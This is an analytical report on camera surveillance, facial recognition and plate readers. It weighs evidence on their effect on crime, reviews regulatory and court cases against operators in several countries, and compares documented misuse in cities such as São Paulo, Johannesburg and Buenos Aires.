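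*License plate reader (LPR) police patrols in crime hot spots* (Lum, Hibdon and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar test in two neighbouring jurisdictions in Virginia. The researchers randomly chose which high-crime areas would get patrols with plate readers, and found no reduction in crime. The US government helped fund both experiments. Neither tested a network like Flock's, where an officer can search months of records from thousands of fixed cameras. Such a network could plausibly do more to solve crimes than a few patrol cars, and a city could test this by choosing at random which districts get cameras first.

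The most favourable large study of facial recognition is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues. They compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 to see how violence changed after police adopted the technology. Adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence and murder, and they found no sign that it widened racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

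The result is worth taking seriously, but cities were not assigned the technology at random. A police force that buys facial recognition may also be hiring better detectives or reorganising its homicide unit. American police in those years also mostly searched for a suspect's photograph after a crime, whereas Project NOLA scans everyone who passes. No controlled study has isolated its effect on crime in New Orleans.

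### The evaluation of Smart Sampa

Bruno Pantaleão and Pablo Nunes tested São Paulo's system more directly in a 2025 evaluation for CESeC, a public security research centre in Rio de Janeiro. Breno de Carvalho Monteiro describes their work in *Internet* (Pinto, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), a volume of conference papers.

An evaluation covering February 2024 to July 2025 compared the change in crime recorded at São Paulo's police stations after the camera programme began with the change at stations elsewhere in the state. If robberies fell by 15% in both places, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. The evaluation found no statistically significant effect on theft, robbery or murder. Arrests did not increase significantly either, whether police caught people in the act or arrested them on warrants. Excluding the cities that border São Paulo, where crime might have moved, did not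 change the results.

This seriously weakens the city's claim about robberies, since it suggests that robberies changed in much the same way in places without Smart Sampa. But Monteiro goes too far when he concludes that the programme failed. He gives no margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether the study ruled out a fall of, say, 5% or was unable to detect one.

The timing also makes a firm conclusion difficult. The city's published results for facial recognition begin on 21 November 2024, so face alerts were probably running for less than half of the period studied, and the network has since more than doubled in size. The lack of an effect on warrant arrests is also less surprising than it seems, because face alerts led to about 200 such arrests a month in a city of 12 million people. That is too few to stand out from normal variation, and police might have made some of those arrests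 without the cameras.

More cameras may not be the best way to improve results. Surveys by the consultancy LCA found large differences in efficiency between camera systems in São Paulo and two other Brazilian states, Paraná and Goiás, according to *Na segurança, inteligência pode valer mais que quantidade de câmeras* (Machado da Costa, 2026).

Smart Sampa costs about $2 million a month to run. If arrests after face alerts were its only benefit, each arrest would cost about $10,000. The system also helps in other ways, so the true cost per result is lower. *Maior sistema de câmeras inteligentes da América Latina* (Prefeitura de São Paulo, 2025), a publicity document, reports that the programme has handled more than 500 emergency calls from victims of domestic violence. Getting help in time benefits these victims even if the robbery rate doesn't change.

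### Why a real benefit would not excuse misuse

If Smart Sampa did reduce robberies by 15%, that would be a strong reason to keep the cameras, but it would not justify leaving 181 logins online for 11 months. Most of the documented misuse contributed nothing to fighting crime. For example, a Lufkin officer allegedly searched for his former girlfriend thousands of times, and a rule that prevented those searches would not have made it harder to catch car thieves.

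Some misuse of cameras is itself a crime. The men who sold video from the Rajkot maternity hospital allegedly committed theft using a camera meant to provide security. A study that counts only burglaries and robberies near a camera would miss both this theft and stalking by a police officer, so it would overestimate the camera's benefit.

Other harms are harder to separate from the benefit, such as those that depend on the threshold for face alerts or on how long a network keeps plate records. The size of the benefit then matters a great deal, and a city that hasn't measured it doesn't know what it is getting in return for mistaken detentions.

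### Why residents may weigh it differently

People who live with violent crime may reasonably accept risks that a critic in a safer city would refuse. In the last three months of 2021, South Africans reported 165,000 violent crimes, and the country's murder rate was more than four times that of the United States. When the Pulitzer Center's reporters walked around Rosebank with their phones out, two strangers separately warned them that the phones would be stolen. Ryan Roseveare, who oversaw the first Vumacam cameras in Craighall Park, said residents felt safer once the cameras went up. He believed the cameras deterred crime but admitted this would be hard to prove.

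Somebody who has been robbed can find a camera worth trying without proof that it works. Mbe Mbele, who lives in Johannesburg's inner city and has been mugged, told Daily Maverick that more cameras made him feel a bit safer, but that only a lasting fall in crime would be a real victory. For him, a 10% chance of avoiding another mugging could easily outweigh the remote possibility that a guard will misuse a record of his car. An outside critic who persuades the city to remove the cameras doesn't face the same risk of being mugged there.

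The people whom the cameras harm also face crime. A gardener who travels from Soweto to work in Emmarentia has at least as much reason to fear robbers as his employer does. He might well choose to have cameras at home and still object to guards questioning him in Emmarentia.

The case for cameras in Brazil rests heavily on how few crimes police solve. *Inteligência e Tecnologia na Segurança Pública* (Borges, 2026), a paper for the think tank Instituto Millenium, cites a poll in which voters ranked security as their main concern. The country has more than 44,000 violent deaths a year. Police solve only 36% of murders and recover 8% of stolen phones, and Borges argues that poor investigation is the main problem. Cameras could help police investigate, provided there are enough detectives to follow up on the recordings.

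## Where regulators and courts did act

In cases against private operators since 2021, regulators and courts in five countries have ruled on whether a camera's benefits justify its intrusion, and they have not always agreed.

| Operator | Who decided | Main rule | Outcome | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViaQuatro, metro line in Brazil | State courts, 2021 and 2023 | Consent and consumer information | No filming without consent; 500,000 reais | Switched off the cameras early in the case |
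| Mercadona, supermarkets in Spain | Data protection authority, 2021 | Ban on using biometric data without a legal exception | €2.52 million fine | Paid and dropped the system |
| Rite Aid, pharmacies in the United States | Federal Trade Commission, 2023 | Ban on unfair business practices | Five-year ban and deletion; no fine | Had already stopped in 2020 |
| Bunnings, hardware shops in Australia | Privacy Commissioner, 2024; tribunal, 2026 | Consent, with exceptions | Face matching allowed; failures of notice and governance upheld | Plans to scan faces in most of its shops |
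| A household in Kenya | Data Protection Commissioner, 2025 | Proportionate use | 200,000 shillings to the neighbours | Had already moved the camera |

### Faces read for advertising in São Paulo

In 2018 ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed advertising screens with cameras in seven stations. It planned to personalise the advertisements by measuring passengers' demographics and emotional reactions, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). Without telling passengers, it used software that estimated each person's gender, age group and emotion, and how long they paid attention.

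Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, sued ViaQuatro. The court soon ordered the company to switch its cameras off within 48 hours or pay 50,000 reais a day, and to put stickers on them. ViaQuatro told the court it had complied. It later turned the screens back on for ordinary advertising, which the order did not forbid.

ViaQuatro argued that its software detected faces without recognising anyone, stored no images and produced only statistics. That may have been true, but in the judgment published by the State of São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição held that the company had to prove it, and ViaQuatro had never asked for an expert to examine the equipment in the stations. It offered an expert's report from an earlier case that three individuals had brought against it and lost. The judge refused to admit the report because Idec and the prosecutors had not been able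 to question the expert. The expert had also tested identical equipment rather than the cameras in the stations.

Idec might well have lost if it had needed to show that ViaQuatro stored images or recognised people, so the decision not to require that proof probably mattered as much as any privacy rule.

The judge also found that the company had violated the consumer code even if its description was accurate, because it had collected images of people's faces for profit without their knowledge. She considered that detecting a face without identifying anyone came close to using biometric data, for which Brazil's data protection law would require specific consent.

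Idec had asked for 100 million reais, but the judge awarded 100,000, partly because nobody had proved that ViaQuatro shared the images or stored them permanently. Idec (2023) reports that an appeal court raised the award to 500,000 reais in May 2023. That is about 1.40 reais for each passenger the ruling protects, based on the figure in Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*. The money goes to a public fund rather than to the passengers. ViaQuatro could still appeal at that point, and it is unclear whether it did.

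Idec brought the case, the public defenders' office joined it, and prosecutors and a children's rights group supported it. No data protection authority took part. The judge ruled on the filming itself, whereas the judge in the 2020 Johannesburg case ruled on a roads agency's powers. But she contrasted advertising with security cameras, which she called acceptable and even necessary in a public transport service, so her judgment would be of limited use to somebody challenging Smart Sampa.

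### Rite Aid's false matches

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission used consumer law against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its private watchlist. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid ran facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts or other trouble. According to the Commission's complaint of December 2023, the watchlist contained tens of thousands of people, many entered from poor-quality pictures. Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and told staff not to reveal it. After an alert, staff might follow a customer around the shop, search them, tell them to leave or call the police.

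The Commission found thousands of false matches, although Rite Aid had not measured how often its system was wrong. Many of the errors were evident from the alerts themselves. In one five-day period, the system issued more than 900 alerts for the same person in over 130 shops, in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. Nobody could visit that many shops in five days, so most of those alerts had to be false.

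False matches were more likely in areas where most residents were black or Asian, and Rite Aid had disproportionately installed the system in areas where white people were not the largest group. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

American law treats a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The Commission could therefore act without proving that Rite Aid had deceived anyone, but it needed evidence of harm. A system that records everyone but has not yet led to a search or an accusation would be harder to challenge.

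Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. The order imposed no fine but required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

By the time the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition, the chain was bankrupt and had already stopped using the system in 2020, while Reuters was investigating it. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025. The ban probably helped few of its customers, but other chains now know that the Commission may treat a carelessly run watchlist as an unfair practice.

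### When a shop may scan everyone

Rite Aid's facial recognition system was so flawed that the US Federal Trade Commission did not have to decide whether a carefully run one would be lawful. Spain and Australia both considered that question and reached different answers.

In 2020 Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, began testing facial recognition in about 40 shops. Its watchlist was unusually narrow, covering only people a court had banned from its premises. But to find them, the software had to scan all staff and customers, including children.

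The Spanish data protection authority ruled in 2021 that Mercadona's biometric identification system was unlawful. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. One exception is for a substantial public interest, but only if a law provides for it, and the authority found that Mercadona was protecting a private interest. It also criticised the company's impact assessment. It fined Mercadona €3.15 million, reduced to €2.52 million for voluntary payment. The reduced fine was about 0.01% of the company's annual sales, but Mercadona still abandoned the system.

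Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, had a much broader watchlist. From November 2018 to November 2021 it scanned everyone who entered 62 of its shops. The list included people the company reasonably suspected of violence, serious theft, organised retail crime or refund fraud, according to the law firm Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*. If a face didn't match, the system deleted its numerical template after about four milliseconds.

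Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against Bunnings in 2024 over its use of facial recognition. Customers had not consented, and signs about the cameras were unclear and sometimes missing, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. The commissioner accepted that the technology could reduce violence and theft but found that Bunnings had collected more information than it reasonably needed. Bunnings released video of attacks on its staff and asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to overturn the decision.

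On 4 February 2026 the tribunal largely sided with the company on whether it could scan faces at all. Australian law lets an organisation collect sensitive data without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with suspected unlawful activity or a serious threat to safety. To decide whether the belief was reasonable, the tribunal asked three questions:

- Did the system work? The tribunal accepted evidence that it had significantly reduced theft.
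- Would something less intrusive have done the job? Bunnings had tried other measures, and its shops are large and full of potential weapons, such as axes and drills.
- Was the intrusion proportionate? The very short storage time and the limits on who had access counted in the company's favour.

Bunnings lost on other points. It had argued that announcing the system would warn offenders, but the tribunal thought a warning might deter them. The tribunal also found that the company should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, the OAIC reports. (The OAIC is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator.)

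The most useful part of the ruling for other cases is the tribunal's finding that storing personal data for even four milliseconds counts as collecting it. An operator in Australia therefore can't escape the law by promising to delete every face that doesn't match. Without this rule, an operator could scan millions of people on a live network and claim to hold data only on the few it was looking for.

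The two countries' laws explain much of the difference. The Spanish authority looked for a statute that allowed the scanning and found none. The Australian tribunal asked whether the company's belief was reasonable, which gives a retailer with good evidence of violence a real chance of succeeding. Both approaches are defensible, but the Australian one takes better account of the risk to shop workers. However, it also lets each retailer decide whether its problem is serious enough to justify scanning, and a regulator may not examine that decision until years later.

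The regulator did not appeal. In OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, the commissioner called the ruling "a useful case study, rather than a green light". Bunnings announced on 1 December 2026 that it would introduce facial recognition in most of its Australian shops, starting in South Australia in February 2027, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026). It now explains the system on its website, a clear improvement on its vague signs during the trial. Enforcement has made the scanning more open, but the expansion means Bunnings will scan many more people.

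Bunnings recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent incidents in its shops in the year to June 2026. The Kyabram Free Press, an Australian newspaper, reports that repeat offenders accounted for 28% of violent or aggressive incidents over five years. If that share also held in the latest year, a perfect watchlist could have helped with about 2,260 incidents. That could have spared many staff fear or injury, but the watchlist would not have helped with the other 5,800 or so incidents.

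Watchlist entries will last 24 months if the person does not offend again. Rita Matulionyte, a technology law expert at Macquarie University, pointed out that it is often unclear who the offender is in a dispute. A customer and an employee who shouted at each other may disagree about who started it, but only the business controls the watchlist.

Other retailers still don't know exactly where the limit is. The regulator has updated its guidance to reflect the ruling, and a similar case against the department store chain Kmart will be heard in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

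### A neighbour's camera in Kenya

Kenya's data protection authority has shown that a regulator can do useful work in cases that involve no large company or advanced software. *Your CCTV's Gaze Must End At The Boundary* (Essien, 2025) describes a dispute between two households. One had installed cameras in 2021 after an attempted burglary, and the neighbours complained that two of the cameras filmed into their kitchen and the area around it.

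The neighbours sought help from mutual acquaintances, a lawyer, the police and the area chief. At a meeting in the chief's office in April 2025, those present confirmed that one camera captured part of the neighbours' home. The camera's owners adjusted it in July. They said they did so out of goodwill and before they had received the formal complaint.

On 20 October 2025, Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner accepted that security was a legitimate purpose but ruled that the owners had to pursue it proportionately and had not shown that they kept the neighbours' property out of view. It treated their adjustment of the camera as evidence that the earlier view was excessive. Kenyan rules allow 14 days to correct excessive use of data after a request, and the neighbours had been making requests since August 2024.

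The Commissioner ordered the owners to pay the neighbours 200,000 Kenyan shillings, about $1,500. This was far less than Mercadona's fine, but it went to the people who had been filmed, whereas ViaQuatro's passengers got nothing. The camera had already been moved, so in practice the ruling compensated the neighbours and showed other owners that delay can cost them money.

The decision is less useful to people filmed in the street. The Commissioner stressed that the neighbours' home was a private space, and a pedestrian outside the gate couldn't make that argument. The neighbours also knew whose camera it was and could see where it pointed.

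### A shared watchlist that Britain's regulator accepted

Facewatch, a British company, runs a facial recognition watchlist for shops. Staff at a subscribing shop report someone they suspect of theft or violence and supply a picture. When that person enters another subscriber's shop nearby, the system can alert its staff. An accusation in one shop can therefore make it hard for someone to buy food in several others.

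The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, investigated Facewatch and found problems. Facewatch agreed to focus on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, to protect vulnerable people better, and to appoint a data protection officer. The ICO closed the case in March 2023 without a fine or a ban. It accepted that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in helping shops prevent crime.

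Britain kept the GDPR's text when it left the European Union, so the ICO and the Spanish authority applied nearly the same rules. But British law expressly lists the prevention of unlawful acts among the public interests that can justify using biometric data. This gave Facewatch a legal route that Mercadona had lacked. The Observer also reported in 2023 that Home Office officials had lobbied the ICO to look favourably on Facewatch, though this doesn't prove that the lobbying changed the ICO's decision.

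The changes have not prevented serious mistakes. In 2025 the BBC reported that staff had told Danielle Horan to leave two Home Bargains shops in Manchester. The software had identified her correctly, but she was on the watchlist over an alleged theft of about £10 worth of toilet paper that she had paid for. Somebody would have had to check the accusation before it reached the second shop to prevent this.

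### Clearview AI and the limits of a fine

Clearview AI, an American company, has no cameras for an inspector to examine, as a shop would. It collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police. An officer can submit a picture of a stranger, including a still from a private street camera, and may get back web pages that reveal the person's name, even if that person has never been on a camera operator's watchlist.

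Privacy groups challenged the facial recognition company Clearview in Europe in May 2021 (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021). The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the European Union. The Austrian privacy group noyb says the company ignored the fines. In 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers.

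In Britain, the ICO fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and served an enforcement notice. Clearview challenged this, and in 2023 a tribunal found that the ICO had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo (2026), *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

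British data protection law applies to a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone, and it loses if the judges disagree. If they agree, it still has to persuade them either that its work isn't sufficiently related to its customers' monitoring, or that the law doesn't cover that work because the customers are foreign governments.

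Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case on the ICO's side, says only governments can claim such protection, not a private company that sells to them. Rijo had the group's written argument but not Clearview's, so this account of Clearview's position comes largely from an opponent.

If Clearview's argument about its customers succeeds, other foreign companies could also collect images of people's faces in Britain and avoid British law by selling searches only to foreign police and security agencies. No ruling on the argument is known.

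An order to delete data appears to threaten Clearview more than the fine does. The company told the court that such an order could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Clearview could treat a fine as a business cost, if it paid at all, but it would have nothing to sell without its photographs.

The clearest restriction on Clearview so far came from the United States, its home country. The ACLU sued the company under an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for taking their biometric data without consent. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies across the United States. The ACLU succeeded where several national regulators could not, largely because Clearview couldn't ignore an American judge.

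### What it took to act

None of these cases seems to have begun with a routine inspection. Reporters exposed Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, press coverage drew the Spanish authority's attention to Mercadona, and the Australian consumer group Choice revealed that Bunnings was using the technology. The Kenyan neighbours could see the camera from their own home. A duty to announce facial recognition is therefore valuable, because people can't complain about a scan they don't know took place.

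Someone then has to find out what the system does. The Federal Trade Commission had Rite Aid's alerts, and the Kenyan dispute required only looking at what the camera showed. The São Paulo judge lacked such access and made the company prove its claims. That approach takes few resources and would suit a country whose regulator has few engineers, but it works only if the court is willing to rule against an operator that keeps its system closed.

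Regulators need technical staff more as surveillance systems become more complicated. The Bunnings case depended partly on what a server held in its memory for four milliseconds. Essien doubts that Nigeria's regulator has the staff or technical capacity to monitor thousands of scattered camera systems, and adds that ordinary complainants struggle to prove what a camera recorded. South Africa's regulator is also short of staff. Either regulator could still handle a case like the Kenyan one, where the main evidence is where a camera points.

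A regulator also needs to be able to stop the filming and order deletion. The fines in these cases were mostly too small to deter a large company. Mercadona could easily have paid its fine every year, but it could not keep using a system that the authority had declared unlawful. Deletion also protects people after the operator has lost interest in them. Without it, Rite Aid would still have held images of its former customers' faces when it went bankrupt.

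Such orders work only against an operator with assets or business in the country. ViaQuatro had a metro concession and Mercadona had its supermarkets. A foreign supplier that provides only the software for a street network may have no local office or bank account, in which case the regulator would do better to act against the company that owns the cameras.

A country without an effective data protection authority can still let others act. Brazilian law let Idec sue on behalf of every passenger, so no commuter had to prove that a camera had captured her face or hire a lawyer over 1.40 reais.

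## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No data protection authority discovered the main harm in any of the six cases. Reporters, researchers, victims and, in Mexico, an FBI source did.

| | Johannesburg | São Paulo | India | Mexico | New Orleans | Flock Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Vumacam, a company | The city and private partners | Shops, hospitals, residents, police | Criminal groups | Homes, shops and churches; a charity runs the network | Flock, which leases cameras out |
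| Payer | Security firms | The city for the platform, partners for their own cameras | Mostly the owners | Criminal groups | Camera hosts and businesses | Police, towns, shops and residents' associations, some with state grants |
| Recognition | Plates, unusual behaviour | Faces, plates | Faces, by police | None documented | Faces | Plates, vehicle features |
| Who writes the watchlist | Police and subscribers | Mainly courts, through warrants | Police | No known list | The charity, partly from police notices | Police and other users |
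| Who can search | Subscribers and police | City guards | Owners; police on demand | The groups | The charity's staff, often for police | Customers; police can search nationwide |
| Documented harm | Guards watched black workers doing ordinary jobs | In a year, 59 people detained over face matches and 141 over outdated warrants; leaked logins | Thieves sold video of hospital patients | Spying on soldiers and police; a hacker's alleged use of the capital's public cameras, followed by killings | Police bypassed the city's rules | Stalking, searches for immigrants and protesters, armed stops of innocent drivers |
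| Who found it | A researcher and reporters | The city's own figures; reporters | Reporters | Soldiers and police; an FBI source | Reporters and a local engineer | Victims, reporters, campaigners |
| What followed | A court let building continue; no known order from the regulator | A police inquiry | Seven arrests; no known penalty for the hospital | Removal of cameras | A pause in alerts, though police kept asking for searches | Criminal charges, cancelled contracts, shorter storage for new customers |

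The most serious harms occurred in the cases that involved the least AI. The thieves who sold the Rajkot hospital's video needed only a password to get it, and according to the FBI, the killings in Mexico involved a hacker, a phone and ordinary city cameras. A regulator that prioritized inspections by how advanced each network was would have left both places until last.

Errors are easier to count in São Paulo because courts issue the warrants, so the city can check whether a person its guards stopped was really wanted. In Johannesburg, New Orleans and Flock's network, users can add a face or plate to a watchlist for their own reasons. If Project NOLA lists a young man because police arrested his friend, correctly recognising him does not count as a false match, even if there was no good reason to list him.

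### Four routes to harm

The best-documented searches by insiders for private reasons were made on Flock's system, which police officers allegedly used to follow partners and former partners. BusinessLIVE's *Vumacam* (2022) describes a private operator in Johannesburg who looks up a plate, finds 14 records of the car and sends the list of places to the security firm that asked. Similar misuse is possible there, because a search for a car belonging to a client's wife would look the same.

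Some owners of security firms may be a risk. The Institute for Security Studies' *Criminal links of South Africa's private security companies also require scrutiny* reports that a businessman suspected of serious crimes owned such a firm. The institute was worried about the firm's guns rather than cameras, but security firms are also Vumacam's customers.

This kind of misuse depends heavily on plate reading. Without it, an officer could park outside a former girlfriend's house, but he could not also watch her office and her sister's flat while doing his job.

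Secondary use by the state depends less on AI. An inspector in Hyderabad needs no software to demand a shop's recordings, but police could not have searched thousands of camera networks by hand for a woman who had had an abortion. New Orleans fits this category only loosely, because the police used Project NOLA's cameras to fight crime, as the hosts intended. However, the police avoided the procedure meant to catch mistakes.

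Outsiders gained access to surveillance systems in São Paulo, Rajkot and, according to the FBI, Mexico City, and some of Flock's cameras streamed openly to the internet. None of this required AI, but analytics makes a stolen login more useful. In São Paulo, the stolen login also gave access to a platform that could be searched by name or number plate.

The software often matches the right person or car to a record that is out of date, as it did with São Paulo's outdated warrants and the old alert on Amber Newell's car in Wisconsin. Before face matching, a warrant that a court forgot to cancel mattered only if an officer happened to check the man's papers. Now a match on any connected camera he passes can lead to a patrol being sent after him.

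One of the best-documented findings from Johannesburg fits none of these categories. The guards who watched the electrician and the builders in 2014 were doing what residents paid them to do. Nobody had stolen a password or misidentified anyone, so an investigator looking only for misuse would have found nothing wrong.

### Buenos Aires: a state-run system

If private ownership were the main problem, a network run by the state should be safer. Buenos Aires launched its police-run Fugitive Facial Recognition System in 2019. The system compared faces on selected street cameras with a national list of people wanted by the courts, much as Smart Sampa does. The city suspended it in 2020, when pandemic masks made it less effective.

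A civil society group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, sued that December, and Judge Andrés Gallardo visited the surveillance centre. The technology magazine WIRED obtained video of the visit, in which the city's security minister assures Gallardo that, by law, the system can search only for fugitives.

The court compared the list of fugitives with the city's requests to the national population registry, which supplies photographs and other biometric data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* reports that the list held at most 35,000 entries, but the city had made 9,392,372 requests.

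The gap between 35,000 people and some 9.4 million requests is not conclusive, because fetching the same people's data every day for about nine months would produce about that many requests. The stronger evidence is that at least 15,459 search records concerned people who were not on the list. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court* reports irregular access to the biometric records of seven million people, including the president and members of the Supreme Court. If that is right, daily updates on the 35,000 can't explain the requests.

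Nobody could establish why those people's data were in the system. Someone had manually erased at least 356 search records, and 17 administrator accounts had unrestricted access but no record of who used them. The users could have been officials following orders, officers checking on neighbours, or both.

Like São Paulo, Buenos Aires had a problem with old warrants. The city told the court that the system had caused no wrongful detentions and blamed errors in the list. The court found that people had been detained for one to three hours, several of them over invalid or expired warrants. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* counts 140 police checks or arrests caused by database errors. One man spent six days in custody because somebody had entered his identity number for another man with the same name.

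Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that the city defended the system by saying it had found more than 1,700 fugitives, including people accused of murder and sexual crimes. If the 140 mistakes are separate from that total, they are about 8% of the combined figure, close to the share of São Paulo's face-alert stops that led to no arrest. The counts aren't strictly comparable, but public ownership clearly didn't make the Argentine list reliable.

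On 7 September 2022 the court ruled that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally. The city had never carried out an impact assessment, entered the system in the register that local law required, or set up the committee meant to monitor it. The court did not strike down the law behind the system. It allowed a restart if the city met these obligations and consulted the public.

Two months later, *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (2022), from the British research institute Chatham House, compared Buenos Aires with a 2020 pilot in São Paulo and found that both had obscure procurement, weak legal grounds and no proper human rights assessment. São Paulo launched Smart Sampa less than two years after that warning.

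The ruling stopped face matching in the Argentine system, which was still off in August 2026, when Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) appeared. But the city had kept buying fixed and mobile cameras and drones that could supply the system with images, and it refused to disclose where they were, citing public safety.

State ownership mattered most once somebody sued. The court treated privacy as a collective right, so the group did not have to show that a camera had scanned any particular person. The court could also hold the city to duties the law placed on public surveillance systems, whereas New Orleans' ordinance doesn't bind Project NOLA.

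### What the African report found

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, published in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, covers state surveillance of public space in 11 countries. It estimates that their governments have spent at least $2.1 billion, mostly on Chinese systems that recognise faces and number plates. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million.

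The true total is certainly higher. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* explains that the researchers had no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending* reports 35,542 smart cameras by 2025, excluding Zimbabwe.

Dividing African governments' spending by the number of cameras gives about $59,000 per camera, compared with about $2,300 for Vumacam at the 2019 exchange rate. The governments' spending also covered command centres, software and training, and the spending and camera totals don't cover exactly the same countries. Even so, a gap this large suggests that governments either bought far more than cameras or paid too much, though secret contracts make it hard to tell which.

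The researchers looked at court records, among other evidence, to judge the effect on crime, and found few prosecutions that relied on the footage. They concluded that there was no compelling evidence of a reduction in crime or terrorism. But Tony Roberts, one of the report's editors, said that no country had made any visible effort to measure effectiveness, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication with its own interest in criticising Chinese exports. If nobody has measured an effect, a lack of evidence is a weak reason to conclude that there is none. Court records would also miss any crime that was deterred, as arrest counts would have in Tobón's Latin American study.

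The evidence on protest varies in strength. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that surveillance was used to monitor activists during Kenya's protests in 2024 and 2025, and that several of them were later abducted. It doesn't say that cameras led the abductors to them. In Mozambique, the government put cameras where the opposition is strong, but these places also have many residents and some crime, which could also explain the choice of locations.

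The claims about Zimbabwe vary in strength. The institute's press release says that government critics fear facial recognition is being used to target them. In *AI* (2026), an interview with CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, the other editor, Wairagala Wakabi, says more definitely that Uganda and Zimbabwe use the technology to identify and monitor protesters, even after protests have ended. The more cautious claim is safer to rely on until someone publishes a case that traces an arrest to a camera.

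Fear of surveillance can keep people away from protests whether or not the software works. Amnesty International interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires in late 2025, including journalists, activists and pensioners, and some said they had become more selective about joining protests. The group was small and drawn largely from people involved in protest or the press, so the interviews can't show how common this is. Search logs would not record this harm, because someone who stays away from a march never passes the camera.

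### What private ownership changes

The state-run systems produced secondary use and wrong matches, so neither problem requires private ownership. But private ownership does give more people a login and lets outsiders demand fewer records. States also have powers that companies lack, such as access to photographs of a whole population and the right to arrest.

Most large networks mix public and private roles. A private company installed the Buenos Aires system, which ran on proprietary software that had no independent audit. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)* describes a Kenyan public safety network of almost 2,000 cameras in which the state gave major roles to Huawei and the telephone company Safaricom. It is more useful to ask who can search such a network and who can read its log than whether it is public or private.

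### Is weak enforcement the cause?

Enforcement was weak in all six cases, so the cases alone can't show what strong enforcement would have changed. Timing and comparisons within countries offer better clues.

Mexico is evidence against a simple answer because its independent data protection institute prevented neither the cameras in Reynosa nor the hacker's alleged work. Both came years before the government abolished the institute.

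Kenya shows that enforcement can be strong against households and weak against the state. Its data protection commissioner made a household pay compensation over a badly aimed camera. Yet according to the Institute of Development Studies, none of the 11 countries it studied, including Kenya, assessed the risks to human rights before introducing surveillance projects. Kenya's courts have been bolder than its commissioner. One court paused a national digital identity scheme, partly because no workable law protected the data, and ordered an impact assessment, though the government appealed.

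Places with more active regulators have had long-running abuses too, such as Rite Aid's faulty watchlist. A regulator that waits for complaints will usually act only after an abuse has gone on for some time.

Other explanations better account for why the cameras are there. High crime in Johannesburg, São Paulo and New Orleans creates a genuine demand for safety. But that demand can't explain how much African countries spent. Mauritius, a fairly safe island country of about 1.3 million people, spent about $350 per resident, while Nigeria, with more than 200 million people and a long insurgency, spent about $2. The researchers also question why Senegal and Zambia invested so heavily given the relatively low threat they face from terrorism.

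Weak policing helps explain why South Africans hire so many private guards and why Lagarde started Project NOLA. It explains Flock less well, since police forces are among its main customers. Running Hyderabad's camera schemes requires a fairly capable state.

Cheap hardware clearly mattered to the Mexican groups and Hyderabad's shopkeepers, but governments may care more about cheap credit. Chinese banks lend on condition that the borrower buys Chinese equipment, and Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries. But loans don't make a government want surveillance. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) finds that African demand and Chinese supply both drive the trade.

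Inequality best explains where private cameras are installed in Johannesburg and São Paulo, and whom the guards question. Better enforcement of data protection law would do little to change that, because guards on a network that complies with the law can still protect paying clients and question other people.

Weak enforcement is the most convincing explanation for why misuse lasted. São Paulo's leaked logins stayed online, apparently nobody read Lufkin's search log, and the New Orleans police judged their own compliance. In each case, an outside inspector with access to the system could have found the problem with fairly simple checks.

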